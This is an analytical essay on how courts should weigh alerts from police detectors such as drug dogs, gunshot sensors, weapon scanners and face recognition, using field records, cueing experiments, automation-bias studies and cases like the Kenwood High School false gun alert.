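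Illinois has unusually good records because it collects data on every traffic stop to detect racial profiling. State law (625 ILCS 5/11-212) requires officers to record whether a dog sniffed the vehicle, whether it alerted, whether anyone searched, and what they found and in what amount.

The Chicago Tribune's *Drug-sniffing Dogs In Traffic Stops Often Wrong* (2011) analysed the scheme's data on suburban police departments for 2007 to 2009. Officers found drugs or drug paraphernalia after 44 per cent of all alerts and 27 per cent of alerts involving Hispanic drivers. The data had serious gaps. The state had not told departments what counted as an alert, the Chicago police and the state police reported no searches based on alerts, and only six departments averaged ten or more alerts a year. In McHenry County, officers found drugs in one of eight searches of Hispanic drivers, against 32 per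 cent of searches overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation in Naperville, where officers found drugs in one of twelve searches of Hispanic drivers, against 47 per cent overall.

The 2023 figures, in the Illinois Department of Transportation's *Illinois Traffic and Pedestrian Stop Study*, are much larger. Dogs sniffed 4,969 vehicles and alerted to about three-quarters of them. Officers found contraband in 58 per cent of the searches that followed. (The study prints a total of 1,646 finds, but its rows add up to 2,096, which matches the percentage.) The share was 61 per cent for white drivers, 63 per cent for Black drivers and 41 per cent for Hispanic drivers. The data include 483 searches of Hispanic drivers' vehicles, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap. The data are still limited because officers judge each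 driver's race by eye, about one agency in six made stops but reported none, and contraband can include things a drug dog does not detect.

Residual odour could explain the gap only if Hispanic drivers' cars smelled of absent drugs more often than other people's. A likelier explanation is that officers called the dog to Hispanic drivers on weaker grounds. Sniffs led to finds 26 per cent of the time for Hispanic drivers and 47 per cent of the time for white drivers. The dogs should therefore have alerted much less often to Hispanic drivers' cars, but they alerted to 69 per cent of them, against 79 per cent for white drivers. Either the dogs were poor at telling cars with drugs from cars without, or something else, such as the handler's expectations, was prompting them, and the figures don't show which. A certificate would reveal neither problem, because the tester decides where the drugs are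 and no driver is present.

### The dog that almost always alerted

On 14 October 2010 a police officer in Bloomington, Illinois, followed a car whose registered owner had a licence that had expired 18 years earlier, and stopped it for drifting out of its lane. The driver, Larry Bentley, changed his story about where the owner lived, and another officer noticed a spare tyre on the back seat. They called for a drug dog named Lex. While Lex sniffed the car, officers searched Bentley with his permission. He had admitted to having a couple of hundred dollars, but they found $1,699 in cash and $6,500 in money orders. Lex alerted, and the officers found nearly 15 kilograms of cocaine in a hidden compartment.

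Bentley challenged Lex's record as a drug dog. In *United States of America v. Larry Bentley*, a federal appeals court opinion, Wood (2015) reports that Lex alerted 93 per cent of the time when officers called him to sniff a vehicle, and that his handler found drugs after 59.5 per cent of his alerts. The handler gave him a toy after every alert in the field. Wood called this "a terrible way to promote accurate detection", since a clever dog would learn to alert every time. In 2012, well after the stop, the police took Lex off duty for two weeks because he had failed two simulated vehicle searches.

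The court upheld the conviction. The trial judge had heard experts from both sides and believed the government's, and appeals courts rarely overturn a choice between experts. Wood added that 59.5 per cent would be good enough even if *Harris* had not given field records less weight. Her court had earlier accepted 62 per cent, and other appeals courts had accepted 57 and 43 per cent. She warned that this should not become "a race to the bottom".

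The two percentages are more damaging together than Wood's discussion suggests. Suppose both describe the same sniffs, which the opinion does not state, and that officers searched after every alert. Then, in 100 sniffs:

1. Lex alerts to 93 cars.
2. Officers find drugs in 59.5 per cent of those, which is about 55 cars.
3. So at least 55 of the 100 cars held drugs before Lex arrived, even if the seven he passed over were all clean.
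4. His alert raised the chance of finding drugs from at least 55 per cent to 59.5 per cent.

If four of the seven other cars also held drugs, an alert did not change the probability that a car held them. If five did, a car was slightly less likely to hold drugs after an alert than before it. Nobody knows how many did, because officers seldom search a car that the dog ignores. The misses that Kagan mentioned therefore matter to this calculation.

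The head of the institute that trained Lex disliked the 93 per cent alert rate but attributed it to Bloomington's officers calling for Lex only when they already suspected drugs. That explains why so many of the cars held drugs, but not why Lex alerted to at least 38 of the 45 or fewer cars in which a search would have found nothing. Residual odour might explain some of those alerts, since people who make officers suspicious may well use drugs.

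The 59.5 per cent figure does estimate the chance that a search would succeed, so Wood had reason to call it sufficient. But nearly all of that chance came from the officers' judgement in calling the dog. US law does not let an officer search a car on a hunch he cannot explain, even if his hunches are usually right, but Lex's alert let officers do so. In Bentley's case, they could also point to facts such as the cash and the shifting story. The government conceded that these facts were not enough without the alert, though Wood thought the concession might have been too hasty.

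The same calculation works for other dogs if their sniffs were counted. The news site HuffPost obtained an Illinois State Police dog unit's reports for 11 months in 2007 and 2008. The dog sniffed 252 times and alerted 136 times, and police found a measurable amount of drugs after about 35 of the alerts (25.7 per cent).

| Dog or dogs | Sniffs | Alerts | Finds | Finds as a share of sniffs | Finds as a share of alerts | Most that an alert can have multiplied the odds of a find |
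|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State police unit, 2007–08 | 252 | 136 | 35 | 14% | 26% | 2.1 |
| All reporting Illinois agencies, 2023 | 4,969 | 3,743 | 2,096 | 42% | 56% | 1.7 |
| Lex, per 100 sniffs | 100 | 93 | 55 | 55% | 59.5% | 1.2 |

The last column assumes that the dogs never missed, which favours them most, and counts alerts that led to no search as alerts with no find. In the certification test, an alert from a dog that barely meets SWGDOG's standard multiplies the odds of drugs by nine. The gap between that figure and the field results suggests that a judge who uses certified error rates to predict what a search will find will overrate the alert. It does not prove that the dogs smelled less accurately on the road than in the test, because some alerts with no find may have been to residual odour or to drugs the searchers overlooked. By contrast, the New South Wales dogs' alerts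 may have raised the odds a great deal and still seldom led to drugs.

### Gunshot alerts that nobody could confirm

In its published accuracy figures, ShotSpotter counts an alert as correct unless the police complain. City auditors have instead looked at what officers found. In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (August 2021), Chicago's Office of Inspector General reviewed 50,176 alerts sent between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1 per cent. Excluding the about 8,300 alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9 per cent. The inspectors linked 1,056 street stops to particular alerts. They also found officers citing the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for a stop or frisk, so unconfirmed alerts were adding to suspicion of people who were there later. Chicago stopped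 using the system in September 2024.

New York's figures are more recent and more detailed. The city's Comptroller, its chief auditor, reported in June 2024 that police had confirmed shootings after 8 to 20 per cent of alerts in the months the audit sampled. In June 2023 officers responded to 940 alerts and sorted them into three groups:

- 122 (13 per cent) were confirmed shootings;
- 47 (5 per cent) were unfounded, meaning that police concluded there had been no shooting;
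- 771 (82 per cent) were unconfirmed.

Kagan's point that a dog's alert may be right even when police find no drugs also applies to unconfirmed gunfire alerts. A revolver does not eject its casings, and a gunman can drive off before anyone arrives. The share of alerts that were right therefore lies between 13 per cent, if none of the unconfirmed alerts was real gunfire, and 95 per cent, if all of them were. Critics tend to quote the low figure as the system's accuracy, and the company's method produces something close to the high one, but the field record alone is not enough to establish which is closer to the truth.

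The field record is much better evidence about what officers will find. Based on the New York figures, an officer who responds to an alert has roughly a one-in-eight chance of confirming a shooting, and the chance that any particular person nearby is the gunman is smaller. This is true even if the microphones are nearly always right.

### Weapon scanners in New York

In the summer of 2024 New York tried Evolv's weapon scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. According to the police, officers scanned 2,749 passengers. The scanners gave 118 false alarms, and officers found 12 knives and no guns. The city accurately described this as a false alarm rate of 4.29 per cent, but only about 9 per cent of the alerts for passengers were right (12 out of 130). Because officers found no guns, the trial did not show how well the scanners detect them.

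Hell Gate, a New York news site, obtained figures from a longer 2022 trial at Jacobi Medical Center in the Bronx. The scanners flagged about a quarter of some 194,000 people who walked through. About 85 per cent of the alarms were false. Most of the rest were for police officers carrying their own guns, and fewer than 1 per cent of all alarms were for anyone else with a weapon. An alarm for a police officer's gun is correct but useless, like a dog's alert to the skiers' car. Counting those alarms as successes would make the scanner's precision about 15 per cent, but the relevant figure for a guard deciding whether to search a visitor who isn't in uniform is below 1 per cent.

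A bag search takes a minute and usually shows at once whether the scanner was right, so these records contain few unresolved alerts. The records still don't show misses. If a passenger carried a gun through an Evolv scanner without setting it off, the scan would appear in the New York figures as successful.

### Face recognition in Detroit and London

In June 2020 Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said that if his officers relied on face recognition alone, it would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time. Days earlier, the press had reported that the city's police had arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, following a face search. Campaigners have quoted the figure ever since, but it was an estimate given at a public meeting, and Craig published no count to support it. It is also unclear what he counted as a misidentification, since almost every face on a long candidate list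 is wrong by design. The remark is good evidence that a police chief who used the software did not regard its output as an identification, but it is little evidence of the software's error rate and no evidence about current software.

In 2018 and 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of the Metropolitan Police's trials of live face recognition in London. The cameras produced 42 matches, and officers could verify only eight as correct. In the year to September 2025, according to the force's own report, its cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false. More than 99 per cent of the alerts were therefore right, although only about one passer-by in 1,500 set one off. Precision is usually poor when the base rate is that low, but the system falsely matched only about one face in 300,000.

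London's figures differ from Detroit's partly because the software is newer and partly because the method is different. London's cameras compare people walking past at close range with a limited watchlist and raise an alert only above a fixed threshold, whereas Detroit's searches often started from a poor still. An officer can also check a live match on the spot by asking for identification. The London figures are therefore not evidence that a name picked from a candidate list is reliable.

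Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were Black. Even a sample this small can be informative. If a third of the passers-by had been Black and the software had been equally likely to wrongly flag people of any race, at least eight of the ten would be Black about three times in 1,000. If half had been Black, it would happen about one time in 18. Interpreting the result therefore requires the proportion of Black people among those scanned, which the force would have to estimate because the system does not record the race of people who walk past without an alert.

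The London record has the gap Kagan described, since it leaves out wanted people whom the cameras fail to recognise, but here a controlled test can fill it. If the 89 per cent recognition rate from the National Physical Laboratory's tests still holds, about 250 more listed people walked past the cameras unrecognised that year.

### Does the residual-odour excuse transfer?

When a dog alerts to residual odour, the alert is still right about something connected to a crime, because drugs caused the smell even if they are now gone. Whether the same reasoning applies to another detector depends on whether its target could have been present earlier and gone by the time of the search.

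A gunshot detector's alert can be correct even if police find nothing, because the gunman may have gone by the time they arrive. Live face recognition can also produce a correct alert that leads to a pointless stop, though this is rarer. For example, the cameras may recognise a man who is still on the watchlist although a court withdrew his warrant last week. In one year, deployments in London led to 962 arrests, fewer than half the number of alerts, partly because police also use the watchlist to check that people are obeying court conditions.

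A lingering smell can sometimes explain a dog's apparent false alert, but camera-based weapon detection has no equivalent explanation. In October 2025 an AI camera system flagged a teenager at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, as having a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. He had been holding a crisp packet. The supplier, Omnilert, accepted that this was a false positive but said that the process had worked as intended, because the software is meant to pass doubtful images to a person. The packet did look like a gun, but the resemblance was accidental, whereas a lingering smell of drugs comes from drugs that were once there. Once anyone had looked at the picture properly, the resemblance made the presence of a gun no more likely. The image also survives, so people can check what the software responded to, whereas a smell is gone by the time of the hearing.

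A vendor that calls its fruitless alerts "unconfirmed" should therefore have to explain what could have been there and disappeared. SoundThinking can do that, but a company whose detector mistakes laptops for guns cannot.

### Rookie dogs and new software

Kagan's remark about the rookie dog applies to software more often than to dogs, because every update that changes how a model scores its inputs produces a version with no field record.

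A dog in its first month has no field record because it has not yet worked. That is a strong objection to making such a record compulsory, as the Florida Supreme Court had, but a weak reason for ignoring records that exist or should exist. Aldo lacked a full log because his handler, Wheetley, did not keep one. A judge can accept a good controlled test as the best evidence available for a new dog and still ask why there is no other evidence for a dog with years of patrols.

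Software also builds a field record faster than a dog does. The Illinois State Police dog gave 136 alerts in 11 months, while Chicago's ShotSpotter system averaged nearly 3,000 a month and London's cameras scan about 60,000 faces in an average week. A developer can save more time by testing a new version on old recordings, which is impossible with a dog because the cars from past stops are gone. But police know the truth mainly about cases that the old version flagged, so the recordings contain few confirmed examples of what it missed. And if the developer trained the new version on those same recordings, the test will overstate its accuracy.

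### What a good log would contain

Illinois's sequence of sniff, alert, search and find is a sound basis for any detector, because it includes the fruitless searches and the sniffs without an alert. Software can keep a fuller log than a handler can, and with less effort. To be better evidence than a dog's, it would need:

- the score for everything the system examined, including cases below the threshold, so that others can see how many alerts a different threshold would have produced;
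- the version of the software and the threshold at the time;
- the image or sound recording behind each alert;
- the decision of any employee who reviewed the alert before the police received it;
- the reason the police pointed the system at this person or place, which for a dog would separate the officers' suspicion from the alert;
- the outcome, with separate entries for a find, other evidence that the target had been there, an innocent cause and no explanation.

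New York's three-way split is close to the last of these, and only with that split can we tell that the true share of correct gunshot alerts lies somewhere between 13 and 95 per cent. The unexplained cases make the range wide, but police could narrow it by firing guns into a bullet trap and setting off fireworks at times known only to the tester, then checking which sounds the system reported as gunfire. This controlled field test would answer both of Kagan's objections, because the tester would know what made each sound.

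Weapon scanners allow a simpler check. Guards could search a random sample of the people who set off no alarm, perhaps one in 200. Because few people carry guns, these searches would seldom find one, so testers would also have to send colleagues through unannounced with weapons.

A fuller log would reduce privacy. The Metropolitan Police deletes the biometric data of people who do not set off an alert, which protects millions of passers-by but also removes the data needed to check whom the cameras missed. Keeping an anonymous count and a distribution of scores would preserve some of the evidence without storing faces.

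Someone also has to fill in the outcome, and an officer who searched and found nothing has a reason to write "unexplained" even when he knows the cause was a car backfiring. A supervisor could compare a sample of entries with body-camera footage. The defence would want to do the same, but would need a court to order the police or the vendor to hand over the material.

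## Examining the particular alert

A certificate and a field record describe a detector's average performance, but a suppression hearing is about one alert, which may have been a mistake. Kagan wrote that an alert from a dog with a good record may still be doubtful if the officer cued the dog or the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. Software has similar weaknesses, because an operator chooses what it examines and another person often decides what to do with the result.

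### How handlers influence dogs

Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, responded to small, unconscious movements of the people watching him, which made him seem to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Dogs also read people closely. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) lists ways Papet saw handlers cue dogs in homeland security training. They changed their tone of voice, circled back to a place the dog had already sniffed, tapped a surface, stared at it, tightened the lead or stood still. A handler can give these cues without meaning to, and can also report an alert that the dog never gave.

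In both cases the alert repeats what the handler already believed. Ensminger and Papet write that if the handler passes his hunch to the dog, its alert "is not independently bolstering the officer's suspicion".

### The church experiment

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested how much a handler's belief affects the results of a search. They recruited 18 teams, all certified to find drugs, explosives or both, and took them to a church that neither dogs nor handlers had visited before. According to their university, UC Davis (2011), they told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper marked the scent in two of the rooms. They had hidden no drugs or explosives. One room had only the paper, one had only decoys (sausages and tennis balls), one had paper at a decoy, and one had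 neither. Each team searched each room twice, for five minutes at a time, for a total of 144 searches. An observer who did not know how the rooms differed recorded where each handler said the dog had alerted.

Handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them wrong. They reported at least one in 85 per cent of the searches, and only one of the 18 teams reported none. In the rooms with red paper, they reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else. They also reported more alerts at the paper than at the sausages and tennis balls, so the handlers' beliefs affected the alerts more than the dogs' interests did.

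The average number of alerts, however, was about the same in all four rooms. The paper influenced where handlers reported alerts, but apparently not how many. Every handler had reason to expect a scent in every room, and the researchers had no comparison group that expected no scent, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 225 alerts were caused by expectation. But it is good evidence that a handler who thinks he knows where the drugs are is more likely to report an alert there.

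Ensminger and Papet raise further doubts. To make the deception convincing, an experimenter had carried sealed bags of marijuana and gunpowder into each room at the start of the day and set them down briefly by the door. The rooms were therefore not truly blank, and some dogs may have responded to residual odour. The rooms also held art supplies and a first-aid kit, which may have contained chemicals that interest a trained dog. The researchers answered that no dog had alerted where the bags had stood. Residual odour also does not easily explain why the alerts clustered at the red paper. The most damaging criticism is that nobody filmed the searches, so no one can tell whether the handlers cued their dogs or reported alerts that did not happen. Which of these occurred matters less to a court than to a scientist, because the alert is worthless either way.

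Lit wanted someone to repeat the experiment on video. Handlers felt she had tricked them and refused to take part in more research. She later described the study to NPR as "a real career-ender".

In the closest follow-up, *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) filmed 20 professional and 39 amateur teams searching three areas, the last of which was blank. They truthfully told half the handlers that there were exactly two hidden scents and that one area had none, and told the other half nothing. This made no significant difference to false alerts in the blank area, where 40 per cent of the professional teams and 51 per cent of the amateurs alerted. Eight amateur handlers had found both scents and so should have known that the last area was empty, yet two still called an alert there.

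This does not refute the church experiment, because DeChant and colleagues never gave a handler a false belief about a particular spot. The two groups also reported the same expectation of finding something in the last area, so the information may not have changed what they believed. Each group had only ten professional teams, so even a difference of two teams alerting falsely in one group and six in the other would not have been statistically significant. A defence lawyer may find it more useful that eight of the 20 professional teams alerted in an empty room.

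Real stops fall somewhere between the two experiments. Ensminger and Papet compare the church experiment to a case in which police have watched a man load a pound of marijuana into a car, and the handler is almost certain the drugs are there. At an ordinary stop, the handler has only a suspicion. But one handler, Gunnar Fulmer of the Walla Walla police, told NPR that his department's dogs alert about 99 per cent of the time because "we already know what's in the car". If that figure is right, an alert from one of those dogs can hardly change the odds that a car contains drugs, for the same reason that Lex's could not.

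### Heald, Peterson and Wilson

The evidence that unfamiliar conditions cause false alerts is weaker than the evidence on handlers' beliefs. In *You Are Not My Handler!* (2018), nine detection dogs worked with both their usual handler and an unfamiliar one. The average share of correct alerts fell from 81 to 54 per cent with the unfamiliar handler, but three of the dogs would not work for him and scored zero. The other six must have averaged about 80 per cent, so the dogs that did alert were right about as often as usual. In *Diving in Nose First* (2021), volunteer teams that had trained indoors went outdoors after one familiarisation session, found 70 per cent of the targets and gave no false alerts. Unfamiliar conditions are therefore a reason to examine a sniff closely, but not enough to discount it. Federal trial judges have examined sniffs closely in three cases where the only problem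 was the alert itself.

In *United States v. Heald*, the dog, Bosco, was working on a hot day, having previously worked only in the cool of the night. The judge listed ten weaknesses, saying of each that it was "alone not enough". The heat affected Bosco, he was often not paying attention, his supposed alert was not the one he had learned, and the sniff took abnormally long. The officer was distracted, could not readily tell whether Bosco had alerted, and later changed his account of how the dog had done so. There was also some possibility of cueing. The judge held that, taken together, these facts would keep a reasonable person from trusting the alert. The totality of the circumstances thus favored the defendant, as it had favored the police in *Gates*.

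The length of the sniff deserves more attention than it usually gets. In the DeChant experiment, amateur teams' false alerts came about 20 seconds later on average than their correct ones, though professional teams gave too few false alerts to make the same comparison. Fred Helfers, who rolls dice to decide where to hide drugs in certification tests, told NPR that new teams sometimes fail when several cars in a row have no drugs. He thinks the handlers "overworked" a car because they could not believe it was empty.

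The issue in *United States v. Peterson* was what counts as an alert. The dog cast (moved about as if tracing a smell) near a headlight, looked at its handler by the passenger door, and looked at him again after smelling the defendant's hand. It never gave its trained signal, which was to sit. The judge called these "weak responses" and found no probable cause. This seems right, because a certification test counts trained signals and so gives no error rate for a glance at the handler, however good the dog is. In *United States v. Wilson*, the judge reviewed the evidence, including video of the dog at the car, and found no credible evidence of an alert or even a cast.

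Video lets a judge compare an officer's account with what happened. Ensminger and Papet describe a Nebraska case from 2000 in which a trooper said his dog's alert was so subtle that perhaps only someone familiar with the dog would recognise it. The court required an "objectively observable" sign and did not find one. In another Nebraska case, from 2008, the video showed a dog circling a minivan once and trying to go back to the patrol car. The deputy pulled the dog to the rear bumper, where it sat. A defence expert testified that the deputy had slowed down and raised his hand just before the dog sat, and the judge agreed that the alert was unreliable.

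A judge may still side with the handler. In a South Dakota case, the majority accepted an alert that a dissenting justice could not see on the tape. She compared the tape with a television demonstration in which the same dog found real drugs, and the dog's two reactions looked quite different. Footage of a dog responding to a known target is probably the best aid to interpreting footage of its roadside sniff. But video cannot show what the dog smelled, and a recording that leaves out the handler's hands and voice misses most of the evidence of cueing.

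### The operator's choices

A face search begins with an image that somebody has selected and perhaps altered. In 2019 the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown's law school reported that New York detectives had edited poor images before searching, for example by pasting in open eyes. In one case a blurred picture of a man stealing beer returned no useful matches, so a detective who thought the thief looked like the actor Woody Harrelson searched with a photograph of Harrelson. Police arrested a man from the resulting candidate list. No test of the software would cover that search, because the photograph showed someone other than the thief.

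The match threshold in use at the time of the alert also matters. After British police chiefs lowered theirs again, a photograph that had produced no match the month before could produce one. Like the dog's glance in *Peterson*, a match below the tested threshold has no measured error rate.

The operator also chooses from the candidate list. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the search that led to Robert Williams's arrest, Michigan State Police got 243 images, and the examiner picked the one the software had ranked ninth for similarity. The paper also cites an experiment in which longer lists led face examiners to pick more wrong people and miss more of the right ones.

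In a gunshot detection system, a reviewer can reverse the software's classification. In a Chicago murder case that prosecutors dropped in 2021, defence lawyers said that ShotSpotter's software had first classified the sound as probable fireworks and an employee had changed it to gunfire. The company denied altering evidence to suit the police. The change may have been correct, but after an override the court is relying on a person's hearing, so it needs to know how reliably that person identifies gunfire and what else they knew.

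### How a suggestion sways the reviewer

Human review is the usual answer to worries about AI flags. Its main weakness is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), 149 people acting as facial examiners compared a photograph of a perpetrator with three faces that a search had supposedly returned. The researchers randomly assigned each face a high, medium or low confidence score. Participants tended to rate the face with the high score as the most similar, and to pick it as the perpetrator. In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with randomly assigned biographical details, and a history of similar crimes had the same effect as a high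 score. A detective who reads a candidate's record before studying his face may therefore overestimate the resemblance.

Telling reviewers to ignore the computer may not help. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a fictitious algorithm was wrong in 20 per cent of trials. People were less accurate in those trials, even when the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. As the title indicates, people rely on the algorithm more when they are in a hurry. It also influences them more when faces are harder to compare, as Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found with masked faces in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. Skill is not a reliable protection either. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025), participants leaned towards the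 decision of a fictional "super-recogniser" (someone exceptionally good at recognising faces), and those who were themselves good with faces leaned just as much.

The software's answer isn't always harmful. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave people the output of a system that was always right, and none of them matched its accuracy. A reviewer who disagrees with an excellent algorithm about a good photograph is more likely to be wrong. His job is to catch the rare false match, so what matters is how often he does.

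Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured this with 801 untrained people and four commercial algorithms. Each person judged 12 pairs of good-quality photographs, nine of which showed two different people whom an algorithm might confuse. The researchers did not show the algorithm's answer, so automation bias played no part. Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches that an algorithm would make only at loose thresholds, and 21 per cent of those it would still make at much stricter ones. They recognised only 67 per cent of true matches.

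A strict threshold removes the obvious false matches and leaves the lookalikes, who also fool people. From these figures, a reviewer's judgment of "same person" multiplies the odds of a true match by about eight at the loose settings but by only three at the strict ones. Strict thresholds are still better overall. If a stricter setting lets through a hundredth of the false matches, the number that get past both the software and the reviewer falls about fortyfold. But a police force should not describe the two checks as independent. The choice of software also matters, since reviewers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some algorithms as from others with similar accuracy.

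Police often use a witness as a further check, and Argueta and colleagues tested how well this works. They had 104 students learn a man's face by sorting photographs, then showed them a lineup of six. In some lineups the "suspect" was an innocent man whom face recognition had returned as the closest match in a database. Students chose the innocent man 8 per cent of the time when the database held 500 images and 20 per cent of the time when it held about 24,000. They chose the right man in 55 per cent of the lineups that included him. A pick therefore multiplied the odds of guilt by nearly seven with the small database and by less than three with the large one. Both databases were tiny by police standards (the Williams search covered 49 million photographs), and the students, unlike most witnesses, had studied the face for minutes. Both differences suggest that real lineups built on a face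 search are weaker evidence than these.

### Kenwood High School

In the Kenwood case, described earlier for its mistaken flag, the human reviewers were right and armed police came anyway. Omnilert's software was watching some 7,000 cameras in Baltimore County's schools on the evening of 20 October 2025, when it flagged an object that 16-year-old Taki Allen was holding. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

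| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | The software sends an alert for review. |
| 7.05–7.06 | Two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7.17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours. |
| 7.23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

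Allen described "about eight cop cars" and officers pointing guns at him. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" he said, according to WJBC. The officers searched him and found the crisp packet on the floor.

The review took about two minutes and reached the right answer. The failure came afterwards, because cancelling the alert did not withdraw it from everyone who had received it. Omnilert also notifies principals, "for awareness purposes", and tells them when an alert is cancelled, but KRDO reports that the principal did not immediately realise the reviewers had cancelled this one. She passed the alert on eleven minutes after the cancellation. One of the reviewers worked with the police, so someone with the police already knew there was no gun when the precinct got the call. The official timeline does not show anyone checking the status of the alert between that call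 and the officers' arrival.

The alert also reached police without any mention of its source. "A suspicious person with a weapon" sounds like something a witness saw. An officer who knew that a camera classifier had produced the alert, and that three people had rejected it, would have had much less reason to draw his gun.

Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reports that Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colour of the packet and the way Allen held it. Allen, who said police had shown him the image, thought it looked like a bag of chips. The Baltimore Banner reports that the company declined to release the image, citing privacy, and that the school system, too, said the technology had worked as intended. The school system promised reminders in annual training and told administrators to take any concerns to its safety office. These steps did not stop alerts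 from reaching principals before anyone has reviewed them. Holding alerts back for review would cause a serious delay of a couple of minutes in a real shooting, but marking every notice "unreviewed", "cancelled" or "confirmed" would cause no delay.

### What a court should ask

A judge should see what the detector examined. For a dog, that means video of the whole sniff and evidence of the weather and of whether the team had worked in a similar place before. For software, it means the original image or recording, any edited version, and a record of who changed what. An expert can then run the original through the same version of the software.

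An examination of the alert should cover what the operator already believed, including whether he had a particular person or place in mind. A dog handler should explain why he paused or went back, and whether the dog gave its trained signal. A face search operator should produce the threshold, the full candidate list and the rank of the person he chose. He should also disclose every other search he ran for the same suspect, because a name that appears only on the fifth attempt, after four different edits to the image, is weaker evidence than it seems from the final printout alone.

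The court should ask whether the reviewer who approved the flag formed his own opinion before he saw the software's score, the suspect's record or a colleague's verdict. It should also ask how long he took, whether his decision reached the officer who acted, and how many flags he has rejected. If he has approved every one of the last 500, his approval of this one adds almost no evidence that it is correct.

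## Obtaining evidence about a detector that cannot explain itself

A judge who asks why a detector flagged a particular car or face may get no answer, sometimes because those who know keep it secret. The vendor may treat its code as a trade secret, its contract may forbid the police to discuss the product, or the police may leave the software out of their reports. The Washington Post reported in October 2024 that officers who had found a suspect with a face search often wrote only that they had identified him "through investigative means". A defendant who reads that would not know to ask about the software.

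In other cases, nobody knows how the detector reaches its result. Face recognition software learns from millions of photographs to turn a face into a list of numbers, and its developers generally cannot say what a given number stands for. A court can order developers to disclose what they keep secret, but not to provide an explanation that does not exist.

### Courts already accept a detector nobody understands

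The best argument for ignoring the missing explanation is that Aldo could not explain himself either. Wheetley could describe what his dog did at the door handle but not what happened in its nose, and Kagan asked how often the dog was right in tests without asking for a theory of smell. If two detectors have the same error rates and the police use them on the same cars, their alerts are equally likely to be right, even if an engineer can fully explain one and nobody can explain the other.

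Test results are good evidence of a detector's reliability as long as the error rates from the test still apply in the case. But a detector can pass a test by relying on the wrong cue, and then its scores don't show how well it performs where that cue is absent.

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that had learned to recognise objects from a standard collection of photographs and was good at recognising horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had a photographer's source tag in the corner, and the program had learned to use the tag to identify horses. When the researchers removed the tag, the program stopped reporting a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, it reported a horse. The ordinary test had not exposed this because the test pictures came from the same collection and had the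 same tags.

A weapon detector could go wrong in the same way. If most of the gun pictures in its training data came from dim security cameras and most of the harmless ones from bright offices, it might learn to treat poor light as a sign of a gun. It would do well on test pictures from those sources and badly in a dim school car park.

### How different is a dog?

Defence lawyers can point to three features of a dog that software lacks, though none is as clear a difference as it seems.

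A dog may have somewhat fewer ways than image-recognition software to learn the wrong thing, because it learns only a handful of known odours. But dogs also rely on substitutes for the target. Dogs trained on cocaine appear to respond mainly to methyl benzoate, a chemical that forms as cocaine breaks down in damp air and that some flowers also give off. A dog might also learn the smell of its trainer's plastic bags, which is one reason certifiers add distracting smells. A chemist can list the other likely sources of an odour and an examiner can put them in the test, but nobody can list everything that millions of training photographs of guns have in common. On the other hand, a tester can run software on a million new pictures, while a certification trial for a dog may hide ten samples. The difference between dogs and software is a good reason to demand larger and more varied tests of software,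 but not to reject software that has passed them.

A dog's handler can also testify, though he cannot say why the dog alerted. Cross-examining him is useful because it brings out how he trained the dog, what he expected to find and whether he tugged the lead. A vendor's engineer could give equivalent evidence about software, probably with better records, but in practice the witness is more often an officer who submitted a photograph and read the result. This puts the defence at a disadvantage, which a court could remove by requiring a witness who knows how the developer trained and tested the system.

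Finally, a bad dog makes mistakes only where it works, but every police force that runs the same version of a program gets the same mistakes. If the software confuses a man with a robber in a still, he will come up again whenever anyone searches with that still, so a second force's match does not corroborate the first. However, one good independent test covers every copy, and a fault that one defendant's expert finds is evidence for all the others, whereas proof that Aldo was unreliable would not have been evidence about the next dog. Defendants benefit only if they learn about faults found elsewhere, which a confidentiality agreement may prevent.

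### Detecting and predicting

Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, asks whether the police may search a car because a hypothetical computer model, known to be 80 per cent accurate, predicts that it is probably carrying drugs. If "80 per cent accurate" means that eight in ten of its predictions of drugs are right, the model does better than the Illinois dogs, whose alerts led to contraband in 58 per cent of searches in 2023. Yet according to Berman, when people rather than machines produced the figures, courts have consistently treated statistical likelihood as too general to meet even the lowest standard of suspicion.

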